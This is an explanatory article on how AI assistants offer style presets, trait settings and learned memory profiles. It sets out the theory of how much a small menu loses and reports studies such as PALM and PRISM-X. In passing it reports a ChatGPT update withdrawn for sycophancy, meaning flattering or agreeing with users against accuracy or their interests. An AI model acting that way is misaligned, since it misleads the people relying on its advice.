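# Value presets and fine-grained personalization for AI assistants

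## Presets, trait settings and learned profiles: what AI assistants let people change

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Alexa+ answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. The company that makes an assistant chooses its default behaviour, which is how it behaves for someone who hasn't changed any settings. Since 2023 the companies have also let people change the default, first through a few named modes and later through finer controls and a memory of past conversations.

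A preset is a named, fixed bundle of behaviour that a user picks from a short list and that is the same for everyone who picks it. The menu is the full list, including the default. Fine-grained personalization adapts behaviour to one person. It can use trait settings, each of which controls one feature, such as warmth, at a few levels or on a continuous scale. It can also use instructions that the user types, or a learned profile, which is a record of the user that the system infers from conversations, ratings or other data and uses when it answers.

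Suppose a person with a salaried job and eight months of savings asks an assistant whether to resign and start a business. If the assistant has presets, she has already picked one, such as "cautious" or "direct", and gets the same adviser as everyone else who picked it. If it has trait settings, she may have put a risk setting at 7 out of 10. If it has a learned profile, she doesn't need to set anything. The assistant has used months of her chats about the mortgage, the manager she dislikes and her half-written business plan to estimate how much risk she would accept.

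These designs differ in how many behaviours they offer and in whether the user chooses one or the system infers it, two questions that people often confuse. Presets offer a few behaviours and typed instructions allow any number, but the user chooses in both cases. A learned profile allows just as many behaviours as typed instructions, but the system chooses. A system can also choose from a small set. Real Talk, a mode that Microsoft offered in Copilot in early 2026, seems to have come close to this. Windows Latest (2026) found that it appeared to switch personalities according to the type of question and the course of the conversation. Researchers call methods active when they use what the user deliberately states or rates, and passive when they infer preferences without being told. Separating the two questions matters because a person who objects to being profiled gains little from having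 fewer options if the software still chooses, while a person who finds thirty settings tiresome may not mind choosing.

### How companies vary an assistant's behaviour

The easiest method is to put text in front of the conversation, because a language model continues whatever text precedes its answer. The company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model processes before the user's first message, and a preset can be a paragraph in that prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reproduces part of the prompt for Nerdy, a since-withdrawn ChatGPT preset. In it, OpenAI instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. Users can add their own text through custom instructions. According to OpenAI, they state what ChatGPT should know about them and how they prefer it to respond, and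 the instructions apply to new conversations until the user changes them. Memory typically works the same way, except that software selects the notes. Because the model processes all of this text together, one instruction can weaken the effect of another.

A second method, steering, changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer of its computation. Researchers record the activations on texts that show some trait and on texts that show its opposite, then subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, *v*, that roughly corresponds to the trait. While the model writes, they replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Since α can take any value, including negative ones, steering suits a continuous dial better than a written instruction does, because nobody quite knows how a model will distinguish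 "be 7 out of 10 bold" from "be 6 out of 10 bold". However, a direction found for one trait can also change others, and a large α makes the text incoherent. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which people who use a hosted assistant do not have. The consumer controls described below work through text and training, as far as their makers have documented them.

Training on preference data changes the model itself. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so the further A's score is above B's, the more likely the judge is to prefer A. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Pooling everyone's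 comparisons produces one default for all users. A developer can also reward different answers under different presets, or in principle train a model on one person's ratings. However, keeping a separately trained model for each of several hundred million people would cost far more than keeping a page of notes on each.

The goblins in OpenAI's title show what can go wrong when a company trains a preset. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to the reward it had designed for the Nerdy preset. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the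 Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to later training that reused some of the model's own goblin-rich answers. A preset can therefore alter the answers of people who never picked it. The goblins were harmless, but the same mechanism could just as well spread a habit of flattering people or playing down risks.

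### From three modes to seven styles

Microsoft built one of the early menus for Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine in 2023. Users could choose between Creative, Balanced and Precise modes, which remained when the product became Copilot. Brink's *Change Conversation Style for Copilot in Windows 11 and Windows 10* describes Precise answers as shorter and more search-focused and Creative answers as longer and more descriptive, with Balanced as the default. Users had to start a new topic to switch modes mid-conversation. The menu later disappeared, and in May 2024 an anonymous user asked on Microsoft's support forum where Creative and Precise had gone.

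Anthropic added presets to Claude in November 2024. Its *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* lists Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and says Claude can also generate a custom style from a sample of the user's writing. OpenAI favored free text at the time. In January 2025 it added boxes where people could describe the traits they wanted and the rules ChatGPT should follow. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) defended the result, saying that one person's customized ChatGPT might respond very differently from another's, "and that's very much by design."

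No single default tone satisfied all of ChatGPT's users in 2025. OpenAI withdrew one update for sycophancy, meaning that the model flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and later made GPT-5 warmer after some users found it cold, according to Dataconomy. In November 2025 OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky to its base styles, and on 19 December it released trait settings called characteristics, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The menu of base styles had eight options at its longest, according to the list in Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now*, and seven after OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026.

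### What people can change in December 2026

ChatGPT has the most elaborate set of controls. Its base styles are Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also lists four characteristics that users can set to More, Default or Less: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Together these make 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. A configuration, meaning the complete combination of settings that affect an assistant's behaviour, also includes what the user has typed and what the system remembers, so the real number has no practical limit. Few people seem to explore even the 567. Komando (2026) reports in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that almost nobody she knows has touched the settings, which is anecdotal but plausible.

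A base style applies to every chat, including old ones. If someone asks for an email, a résumé or code, however, ChatGPT follows the request and its context instead of the selected personality. OpenAI also warns on its help page that a saved memory can override or reduce a personality's traits. A person who once told ChatGPT to be encouraging and later selects Candid may therefore get milder replies than the preset would otherwise produce, so two people who have both picked Candid can get different behaviour. Komando advises readers to search their custom instructions and memories for old preferences that conflict with the preset they chose.

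ChatGPT's memory has changed from a list into a profile, in stages described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. From April 2024 the assistant saved individual facts, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". From April 2025 it also drew on past chats through a background process. In June 2026 a more capable version of that process began to synthesize the whole memory and update it over time, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. The profile covers explicit instructions, stated constraints such as being vegetarian, and implicit preferences. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the profile's sources include past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI says the summary may omit details and the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped the answer.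 Caswell, in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, points out that a wrong assumption the system made about a user can shape every later answer and is harder to see than a wrong fact she stated herself, which she can spot and delete.

Claude is moving away from presets. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces the removal of the styles menu and the Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets. A fourth preset, Learning, becomes a skill, a reusable set of instructions that the user installs and then activates in a conversation. Users' custom styles also become skills, which are off until users enable them. Anthropic suggests that everyone else type the tone and format they want into Claude's general instructions. Claude's memory has expanded over the same months. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that free users gained memory in March 2026 and that in July separate,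 categorized entries replaced a daily summary. Since August users have been able to read, edit or delete each entry, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Memory is on by default for individual plans, but it excludes health, religious beliefs, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in.

Google personalizes Gemini mainly through typed instructions and a learned profile. Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) describes persistent instructions for "style, tone, and formatting preferences" that now apply in Gmail, Drive, Chat, Slides and Sheets as well as Docs. With the profile, which Google calls Personal Intelligence, Gemini can draw on past chats, Gmail, Calendar, Photos, YouTube history and data from Search, Maps and Shopping if the user gives permission. In March 2026 Google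 limited the feature to adult subscribers in the United States who chatted in English. Users can turn it off for one conversation or ask for the same answer again without personalization. The second option is unusually good because it lets users see how the profile affected an answer, even though they cannot inspect the inferences behind it.

Microsoft has tried several ways of personalizing Copilot. In October 2025 it announced Real Talk, a style that "challenges assumptions with care" (Microsoft, 2025). By March 2026 it had closed the mode and archived the conversations, telling Windows Latest that Real Talk had always been an experiment. Microsoft has also tested a menu of a few preset styles, although TestingCatalog's *Microsoft tests new personality selector for Copilot* reported that only the default setting was available. According to Microsoft, the workplace version of Copilot lets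 users type custom instructions in its settings and, when memory is on, automatically saves details such as communication style, favourite topics and work goals.

Amazon's Alexa+ has the purest presets of the five. It offers four styles, Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy, which Amazon says change the assistant's tone but not its capabilities. According to Thurrott's *Amazon Gives Three New Conversation Styles to Alexa+*, which covered the first three, Amazon built them from five variables: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. Each preset is in effect a saved combination of five trait settings that users cannot adjust separately. Presets and trait settings can therefore use the same underlying system, with designers deciding how much of it users can control.

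### Where style turns into values

A style setting changes how an assistant says something, while a value setting changes what it recommends, weighs or refuses. If an assistant answers the same question under two settings and the advice is the same apart from tone, the setting is a matter of style. Companies describe nearly all the named modes they offer this way. OpenAI says that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reported that the company said the same of the characteristics. Anthropic distinguished Claude's styles, which concerned format and delivery, from instructions, which supply context and guidance. Emoji and bullet points are plainly matters of style. Komando likewise warns users that the settings change tone but not accuracy.

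OpenAI's sample answers mostly support this. Asked whether ants farm fungi, the assistant answers yes in all seven base styles, sometimes with a joke. The answers differ when the question calls for judgement. In one example, a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The Professional, Friendly and Candid answers all say that she probably is. The Efficient answer says that she is assuming intent from silence and cannot conclude anything without more data, and the Default answer reassures her without giving a verdict. The samples show that a style can change the substance of an answer, but they do not establish how often, because they are OpenAI's own illustrations and many are only opening lines.

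Even changing an assistant's warmth can slightly change the content of its answers. OpenAI specifies that an answer with less warmth should keep the same length and completeness. In its example about preparing for a job interview, however, the cooler answer recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warmer one says "You've got this" and omits both recommendations.

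Candour is the clearest example of a style that is also partly a value. The Candid preset is meant to point out risks, gaps and trade-offs clearly, which affects an answer's content as well as its tone. Komando says ChatGPT's default reply to a request for criticism opens with a compliment, which makes people read the rest too favourably. She offers no test of this, but if she is right, reordering the same sentences could change what a person decides.

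The presets also differ in deference, meaning how far the assistant leaves the judgement to the user. OpenAI describes Friendly as guidance that helps users make their own decisions and recommends Candid for moments when someone needs another person to "just say it". A preset can also affect how cautious an assistant is, even if its label doesn't mention caution. Output styles in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rewrote the system prompt. In the version that Anthropic documented in September 2025, any style other than the default dropped some built-in instructions, including one to verify code with tests. A programmer who wanted fuller explanations could therefore also have got less checking.

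Learned profiles go further than any of the named modes because they routinely change what the assistant recommends. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests Chinatown, food markets and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. With memory, it suggests a bird park and a night safari and tells the user to skip Sentosa, citing their liking for wildlife photography and dislike of cramped seating. The same process would apply to questions about money, medicine or politics. Anthropic leaves religion and politics out of Claude's memory by default, which keeps some of the most value-laden material out of the profile unless the user asks for it.

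The advice given to the person thinking of resigning can depend on whether "cautious" and "direct" are style settings or value settings. If they are style settings, she gets the same recommendation under both presets, hedged in one and blunt in the other. If they are value settings, an assistant on the cautious preset gives more weight to the lost salary and may tell her to test the business at weekends first. An adviser can also be both cautious and blunt, so a menu that makes her choose between "cautious" and "direct" combines two separate choices, how much risk to accept and how plainly the advice is worded.

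Her risk setting of 7 is a value setting by any definition, and no company described here sells one. The number would also need an explanation. "Advise going ahead if the chance of losing the savings is below 70%" is legible, in the sense that she or an outsider could correctly predict the assistant's behaviour from the description, but a 7 alone is not. The learned profile mixes facts about her with guesses about her values. Any good adviser would want to know that she has a mortgage, whatever her values. But the system may have guessed that she is bold from a few angry messages about her manager, and that guess could tip the advice towards resigning even though she never said she wanted to take the risk.

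## How much a small menu loses in theory

A menu of a few presets will rarely contain exactly the behaviour a given person wants. The loss from the menu is the gap between the behaviour that would suit each person best and the nearest preset, averaged over all users. It depends on how people's ideal settings are distributed and on how much a gap of a given size matters. The same geometry applies to style and value settings, although some of its assumptions suit style better.

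### One trait

A simple model has a single trait, the amount of risk an assistant should recommend, on a scale from 0 to 1, and assumes that people's ideal settings are spread evenly along it. If a person's ideal is *x* and the nearest preset is *p*, her loss is (*x* − *p*)². Because the distance is squared, a preset 0.4 away from her ideal is four times as bad as one 0.2 away.

A single default does best in the middle, at 0.5, where it leaves a mean squared miss of 1/12. *K* presets can be placed by dividing the scale into *K* equal stretches and putting one preset in the middle of each. Each stretch is then a copy of the original problem shrunk by a factor of *K*, so the squared misses shrink by *K*² and the mean falls to 1/(12*K*²). Three presets therefore remove 89% of the loss left by one default, and five remove 96%. In *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman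 divergences*, Boutoille and Pagès (2026) restate a theorem that no other placement does better. Quantization means rounding a continuous quantity to a few values, as a menu does with people's preferences.

The woman who is thinking of resigning wanted a risk setting of 7 out of 10, or 0.7. A single default at 0.5 misses her ideal by 0.2. With three presets, at about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83, the nearest one misses by 0.13. With five, one is exactly 0.7.

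These percentages make a small menu look a little better than it is, because squaring makes small misses almost vanish. If the loss is the size of the miss, its average is 1/(4*K), so three presets remove 67% of it and five remove 80%. By either measure, going from one behaviour to three reduces the loss more than going from three to an unlimited number.

Users' real ideals aren't spread evenly, so the best presets won't be evenly spaced. *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (Pagès, 2007) explains that in the best menu for squared loss, each preset sits at the average ideal of the people it serves. A company that knew its users' ideals could therefore assign everyone to the nearest preset, move each preset to the average of its group, and repeat until nothing changed. For one trait and a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve,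 only one menu would stay unchanged under this procedure, and it is the best one. With several traits, the procedure can stop at a worse menu.

### Several traits

Now suppose that people differ in four ways: how much risk they accept, how bluntly they want to hear things, how much warmth they like and how much they want the assistant to leave the judgement to them. If the four ideals are independent and each is spread evenly across its scale, a single default leaves a total squared miss of 4 × 1/12, or 1/3. Offering three levels of every trait removes 89% of this loss but takes 3⁴ = 81 presets, one for each combination. Three presets that differ only in risk remove 89% of one quarter of the loss, or about 22%. Adding more presets that differ only in risk could never remove more than 25%.

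Arranging the presets more cleverly helps only a little. Three presets that vary two of the traits can remove roughly 30% of the loss. For large menus covering two traits, the ideal pattern is a honeycomb, but its squared error is less than 4% below a square grid's, based on constants from Boutoille and Pagès.

Zador's theorem, which dates from the 1960s, gives the general rule. With *d* traits, the typical miss of the best menu shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−1/*d*) as the number of presets, *K*, grows. Halving the typical miss therefore takes about twice as many presets with one trait, 16 times as many with four and 1,024 times as many with ten. Squared distance treats an assistant that is too bold as no worse than one that is equally too cautious. Boutoille and Pagès prove the same rate for a broad family of smooth loss measures in which the two errors can have different weights, so unequal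 weights change the size of the loss but not how fast the number of presets must grow.

Trait settings avoid much of this problem. Four controls with three levels each also produce 81 combinations, but the user sees 12 options and makes four choices instead of reading 81 descriptions. ChatGPT's four characteristics have this structure, although they concern style. If people's ideals are independent, the theory favours trait settings over presets, as long as people are willing to set them.

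### Why correlated traits rescue the small menu

The loss from a small menu depends less on the number of traits than on the number of independent ways people differ. If everyone who accepts more risk also wants proportionally blunter wording, less warmth and less deference, a single number describes each person's preferences. Three presets placed along that scale then remove 89% of the total loss across the four traits.

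Partial correlation gives part of this benefit. Let ρ be the correlation between every pair of the four traits, with each scale oriented to make it positive. The common direction then accounts for (1 + 3ρ)/4 of the total variation. If people are spread evenly along that direction, three presets along it remove 8/9 of that share. This is 22% of the total variation when ρ is 0, as found above, 56% when ρ is 0.5, and 76% when ρ is 0.8.

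If users fall into a few tight clusters, the loss is even smaller, and one preset per cleanly separated group leaves almost none, however many traits there are. Whether people's values cluster this way is an empirical question. Either way, the presets must match how traits combine among users. If the woman with the business plan wants cautious advice in blunt words, no point on a scale from "cautious" to "direct" offers that combination, so adding "very cautious" and "very direct" would not help her.

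### Results from economics

Economists have studied the same problem in electricity rationing. During its power shortages, California used rolling blackouts, which cut off almost every customer in turn, regardless of how much they needed the power. An ideal scheme would rank all customers by how much they valued supply and serve them from the top down. But a ranking with so many levels is hard to run and hard for customers to understand, so McAfee (2002), in *Coarse Matching*, asked how much of the benefit a scheme with only two classes of customers would capture.

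In the simplest version of the problem, each member of one group is paired with a member of another, and the value of a pair is the product of its members' types. Types in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Random pairing produces an average value of 1/4, and perfect sorting, which pairs equals, produces 1/3. With two classes, the bottom halves of the two groups are paired at random with each other, as are the top halves, for an average of ½(1/4)² + ½(3/4)² = 5/16. Two classes achieve 75% of the gain from perfect sorting.

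McAfee proved that two classes achieve at least half the gain if the dividing line is at the mean of either group and both distributions meet two conditions. The conditions are that *F*/*f* rises with *x* and (1 − *F*)/*f* falls, where *F*(*x*) is the share of people below *x* and *f*(*x*) is how densely people are packed at *x*. In effect, the density cannot change too sharply and the tails cannot be too heavy. Bell curves meet both conditions, and two classes then achieve 2/π of the gain, or about 64%.

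The result also applies to presets. If both groups have the same distribution and each preset sits at the average of its class, the share of squared miss that two presets remove equals the share of the gain that two classes secure. So for any trait that meets the two conditions, adding a second preset to a single default removes at least half the loss. The 75% above is what the one-trait formula gives for two presets, 1 − 1/2².

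The result can fail when these conditions don't hold. McAfee constructs a family of distributions with very heavy tails for which the fraction falls towards zero. One dividing line can separate the people at one extreme from the middle, but it leaves those at the other extreme grouped with the middle. This could happen with a value on which most users roughly agree and a few want something very different. The conditions are enough to guarantee the result, but a menu can also do well without them. For example, a population that splits into two tight camps breaks the conditions, yet two presets serve it almost perfectly.

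For more than two classes, McAfee cites Wilson's *Efficient and Competitive Rationing* (1989) for the finding that the loss from *n* priority classes is of order 1/*n*², the same rate as in the one-trait formula. *Generalized coarse matching* (Shao, 2016) later extended a bound of this kind to a much wider range of matching problems. Wilson adds that priority classes achieve most of the available gains provided that customers' preferences are stable. A preset that applies to every chat also depends on stable preferences. Someone who wants blunt criticism of a business plan and gentleness after a bereavement has no single ideal setting, and a longer menu helps her only if she switches between presets.

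Bergemann, Shen and colleagues make the link to quantization explicit in *Mechanism Design with Limited Information*. In their model, a seller offers *n* quantities of a good to buyers who each have an ideal quantity between 0 and 1. The welfare loss is half the mean squared miss, where a miss is the gap between a buyer's ideal and the quantity they get. This loss is 1/(24*n*²) when the ideals are spread evenly and at most 1/(8*n*²) for any distribution. The second figure holds because, when the scale is divided into *n* equal pieces, the variance within a piece cannot exceed 1/(4*n*²). With three presets, the root-mean-square miss therefore never exceeds a sixth of the scale. This doesn't contradict McAfee's heavy tails, because a scale that ends at 0 and 1 limits how far anyone's ideal can be from a preset.

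In their model, a seller who maximizes revenue also chooses a different menu from one who maximizes welfare, and serves fewer people with a short menu than with an unlimited one. If buyers are evenly spread, this seller serves only the top third of them with a one-item menu, compared with the top half with an unlimited menu. The small losses above were calculated on the assumption that whoever chooses the presets is trying to suit the users.

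All the 1/*n*² results depend on ordering people along a single line. They support a small menu for one trait, or for several traits that vary together, but provide little evidence about four independent traits.

### Building a menu of models with PALM

In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models. Their algorithm, PALM, builds a small set of model versions, called a portfolio, in which every user has at least one that is nearly the best possible for them. They suggest the portfolio could serve as a menu of presets for people who cannot state their preferences as numbers.

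PALM represents a preference as a set of weights. The developer supplies *d* reward functions, each of which scores answers for one quality, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. A user's weights *w*₁, …, *w*_d are zero or positive and add up to 1. The value to her of a model version π is

J_w(π) = *w*₁*R*₁(π) + … + *w*_d*R*_d(π) − *f*(π),

where *R*ᵢ(π) is the average score of π's answers on reward *i* and *f*(π) is an optional penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, represents users in much the same way, with personal weights on shared features of an answer.

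Let opt_w be the highest value that any version can reach for the weights *w*. A portfolio is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every possible *w*, it contains a version whose value is at least (1 − ε)opt_w − δ. If ε is 5%, δ is 0.01 and the best possible value for some user is 0.80, the portfolio must contain a version worth at least 0.75 to her.

The algorithm begins by reducing the infinite range of weights to a finite grid. Even spacing works badly. On a grid with steps of 0.1, a user with weights (0.95, 0.05) can end up at (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the importance of her second reward. PALM instead uses the levels 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on up to 1, which grow by a constant factor from α onward. It sets one weight to 1, tries every combination of these levels for the others, repeats this for each reward, and rescales each combination so that the weights add up to 1. Small weights then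 get finer steps, down to a limit set by α.

Training a version for every grid point would take a lot of compute, so PALM trains one only where the existing versions might fall short. For each point, it tracks the value of the best version found so far and an upper limit on what a new version could achieve. One such limit is that the best value for a blend of two sets of weights cannot exceed the same blend of their best values. If the best value is 0.9 for a user who cares only about helpfulness and 0.7 for one who cares only about harmlessness, a user who weighs them equally can get at most 0.8. If an existing version already gives that user 0.79, a new one could add at most 0.01, so PALM skips that point. It trains the next version where the possible shortfall is largest, updates the limits, and repeats until the portfolio covers every point within the tolerance.

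In the last step, PALM discards the versions it doesn't need. It keeps the version that covers the most grid points, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining points until all are covered.

The guarantee holds because, with weighted sums, a version that is best for one user is nearly best for another with similar weights. A fine enough grid therefore includes a nearly best version for every user. Kang assumes that each user's best answer beats every alternative by a fixed margin. Under that assumption, a small enough change in the weights doesn't change which answer is best, so the loss may be zero.

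Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio has ε of at most 2μ and contains at most

*d* × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(*d*−1)

versions. For three rewards, with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the bracket is about 278 and the bound is roughly 232,000 versions. A fourth reward raises it to about 86 million. And the promise that comes with these numbers is modest, because ε can be 20% and δ can reach 0.09 times the largest total reward, before any allowance for the penalty. The exponent *d* − 1 reflects the same growth with the number of traits as Zador's theorem, reduced by one because the weights must add up to 1.

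In practice the portfolios were very small. The table shows the largest one that Kim and colleagues report for each of four tasks. The shortfall is the largest they found across the test weights they sampled, as a percentage of what the same method achieved when they ran it specifically for those weights.

| Task | Rewards used to build the portfolio | Grid points | Versions produced | Versions kept | Largest shortfall |
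|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 (brevity, helpfulness) | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Safety Alignment | 2 (helpfulness, harmlessness) | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 (helpfulness, harmlessness, humour) | 61 | 14 | 6 | below 0.01% |
| HelpSteer | 4, chosen from 19 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% |

Brevity and humour are mostly matters of style, while harmlessness is a matter of values. A few versions can still cover a trade-off that involves values. In the Safety Alignment task, the worst-served test user lost 44% of the achievable reward with one version, 5.4% with two and 1.6% with three.

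HelpSteer is the most striking case because its reward model scores 19 qualities. Kim and colleagues measured how these scores correlated across 2,000 answers and picked four that overlapped little: coherence, safety, code readability and a general quality score called Prometheus. When they tested portfolios built on those four with weights for all 19, the largest shortfall with three versions rose only from 14% to 17%. Four scores could stand in for 19 because the rewards were correlated, much as a single line of presets can replace a grid when traits are correlated.

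The test was fairly easy, though. Half of the 100 test users cared only about the original four rewards. Another 40 had weights drawn at random across all 19, which gives a user's most important reward only about 19% of the weight on average. These users want nearly everything in moderation, so they are easy to serve with a compromise. The remaining ten had more lopsided weights. A small menu is most likely to fail a user who cares almost entirely about one of the 15 unselected rewards, and such users would have been rare in the sample.

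In some tasks, the placement of the versions mattered as much as their number. With three versions on the four HelpSteer rewards, the largest shortfall was 14% for PALM and 38% for evenly spaced weights. The comparison favored PALM, which produced 9 to 13 versions and kept the best three, while the evenly spaced method produced only three.

An example from Safety Alignment shows how even spacing can waste a place on the menu. The three versions on an evenly spaced menu were asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The version with all the weight on the first reward answered that it depends on your perspective. The version with all the weight on the second answered that it is not wrong, and the version that split the weight equally gave nearly the same answer with a few garbled words. PALM kept the two extremes but replaced the equal split with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, and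 that version answered that people generally consider it wrong.

That third answer also raises a problem for trait settings. It came from a mixture of the two rewards, but its verdict was not a compromise between the verdicts at the extremes. A user who moved a slider from one end to the other could have gone from "it depends" through "wrong" to "not wrong". This is only one question put to one small model, but it suggests that numerical weights can poorly describe what an assistant will do. Kim and colleagues similarly note that a user who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness may still dislike what weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce. She can judge a few finished versions more easily than she can choose the numbers, and a company can test a few versions more cheaply.

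### What the guarantees assume

PALM's guarantee covers every weighting of the rewards on the developer's list. If none of those rewards measures respect for a user's religious duties, no weighting can express that concern, and a portfolio that is nearly optimal for the listed rewards can still serve her badly. In the four-trait calculation, a trait that no preset varies contributes its full share of the loss, however long the menu becomes. Fine-grained systems that rely on a fixed list of rewards or sliders have the same gap, although typed instructions let a user name what the developer left out.

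Weighted sums also assume that enough of one quality can make up for a lack of another. This is reasonable for brevity and humour, but less so for someone who rejects interest-bearing loans on religious grounds, because she finds a plan that relies on a small loan as unacceptable as one that relies on a large one. Squared distance has the same weakness, since it treats a near miss as almost harmless. The theory is therefore more convincing for style settings than for values that people hold as rules.

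The shortfalls in the table are losses of reward, which is only an estimate of what people want. Automated scoring produced all the rewards in these experiments, and no users rated the portfolios. The percentages also depend on where the scale's zero is set. A fall from 0.50 to 0.45 is a 10% loss, but if 1 is added to every score, the same fall becomes a 3.3% loss, from 1.50 to 1.45, even though the answers haven't changed. For HelpSteer, Kim and colleagues set zero at the average score of the original model's answers, so a 6.8% shortfall doesn't mean that anyone would be 6.8% less satisfied.

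All the calculations so far compare the menu with perfect personalization, which no real system provides. A learned profile only estimates each person's ideal setting, and its errors count as misses too. Three well-placed presets on one evenly spread trait leave a root-mean-square miss of 0.096, so a profile does better only if its estimates are typically within about one point on a ten-point scale. With four independent traits, a profile can do better after learning only a little about the user, because even the better arrangement of three presets leaves a typical miss of about 0.24 on each trait, against 0.29 for a single default. These figures assume that everyone picks the preset that suits them best, so mistaken choices would also raise the menu's loss.

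## How much finer personalization adds when people test it

The benefit of finer personalization depends on how well a system can learn people's preferences and on whether people notice or value the result. In the largest direct test, participants rated a model trained on their own preferences only about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than one trained on everyone's.

### Everyone's ratings or each person's own

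For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models in 2023 and rated the answers. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to try models trained on those ratings (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026).

Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with no further training. For the pooled model, the researchers trained Llama on all the PRISM ratings together, so it treats every user alike. The individual model learned from the same ratings, but it also learned a code for each person. Each code consists of ten lists of numbers that the software inserts before the conversation in place of words. It is a weighted mix of components that all users share, so one person's ratings can help the model serve others with similar tastes. The prompted model had no further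 training, but its system prompt included a written description of the person.

Participants held four rounds of conversation: one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw answers from all four models and picked the best. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and saying what they would hypothetically pay for each. The table shows ratings and payments as differences from the generic model's.

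| Model | Picked as best first answer | Rating | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training produced about three quarters as much improvement as individual training. Kirk and colleagues' estimated odds for first answers imply that people choosing between two models would pick the individual model over the generic one 59% of the time and over the pooled one 53% of the time. After the full conversations, the individual and pooled models no longer differed reliably in the share of people who ranked them first.

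Even the 1.5-point advantage depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. Errors affected 6.7% of conversations and were most common with the pooled model, and people gave a model very low ratings when its first reply failed. Kirk and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Without the correction, the gap is 4.0 points, but when they instead removed the affected conversations, rounds or people, it was between 0.4 and 0.9. The true advantage is probably closer to one point than to four.

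PRISM-X did not include presets, but its pooled model is equivalent to a menu with one preset. If a menu of three presets built from the same ratings fell between the pooled and individual models, as the theory predicts, it would score less than 1.5 points below the individual models. That limit applies only to what this method could learn from the original study, which collected about 46 ratings per person. A profile based on months of conversation would draw on much more data. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that pooled training may already personalize a little, because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions and the model can learn which answers suit which questions.

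People rated whole answers, so the ratings reflect both style and values. In the preference results, the advantage of individual training was not reliably larger in the rounds about values and controversy than in the other rounds. It should have been larger there if individual training mattered mainly for values.

### Looking for individual preferences in more data

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for individual differences in PRISM and in Community Alignment, a larger dataset of preferences from five countries. They fitted a reward model in which each person's weights are the sum of a shared part and a personal part. Setting every personal part to zero leaves a single model for the whole population. If individual preferences matter, this model should be worse at predicting which of two answers a person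 prefers.

Finer personalization made almost no difference on Community Alignment. The part shared by all users raised accuracy from about 64% to 67%, and the parts specific to each person changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain it. For new users, a personal part fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because it fitted noise.

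Eldagla and colleagues also checked that their method could find individual preferences. They invented 60 users with conflicting tastes and found that a user's own weights predicted that user's choices more accurately than another user's weights did, by 40 percentage points on average. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore have detected strong differences like these, but it might have missed weaker ones. It can also miss differences that its underlying reward model represents in a more complicated way.

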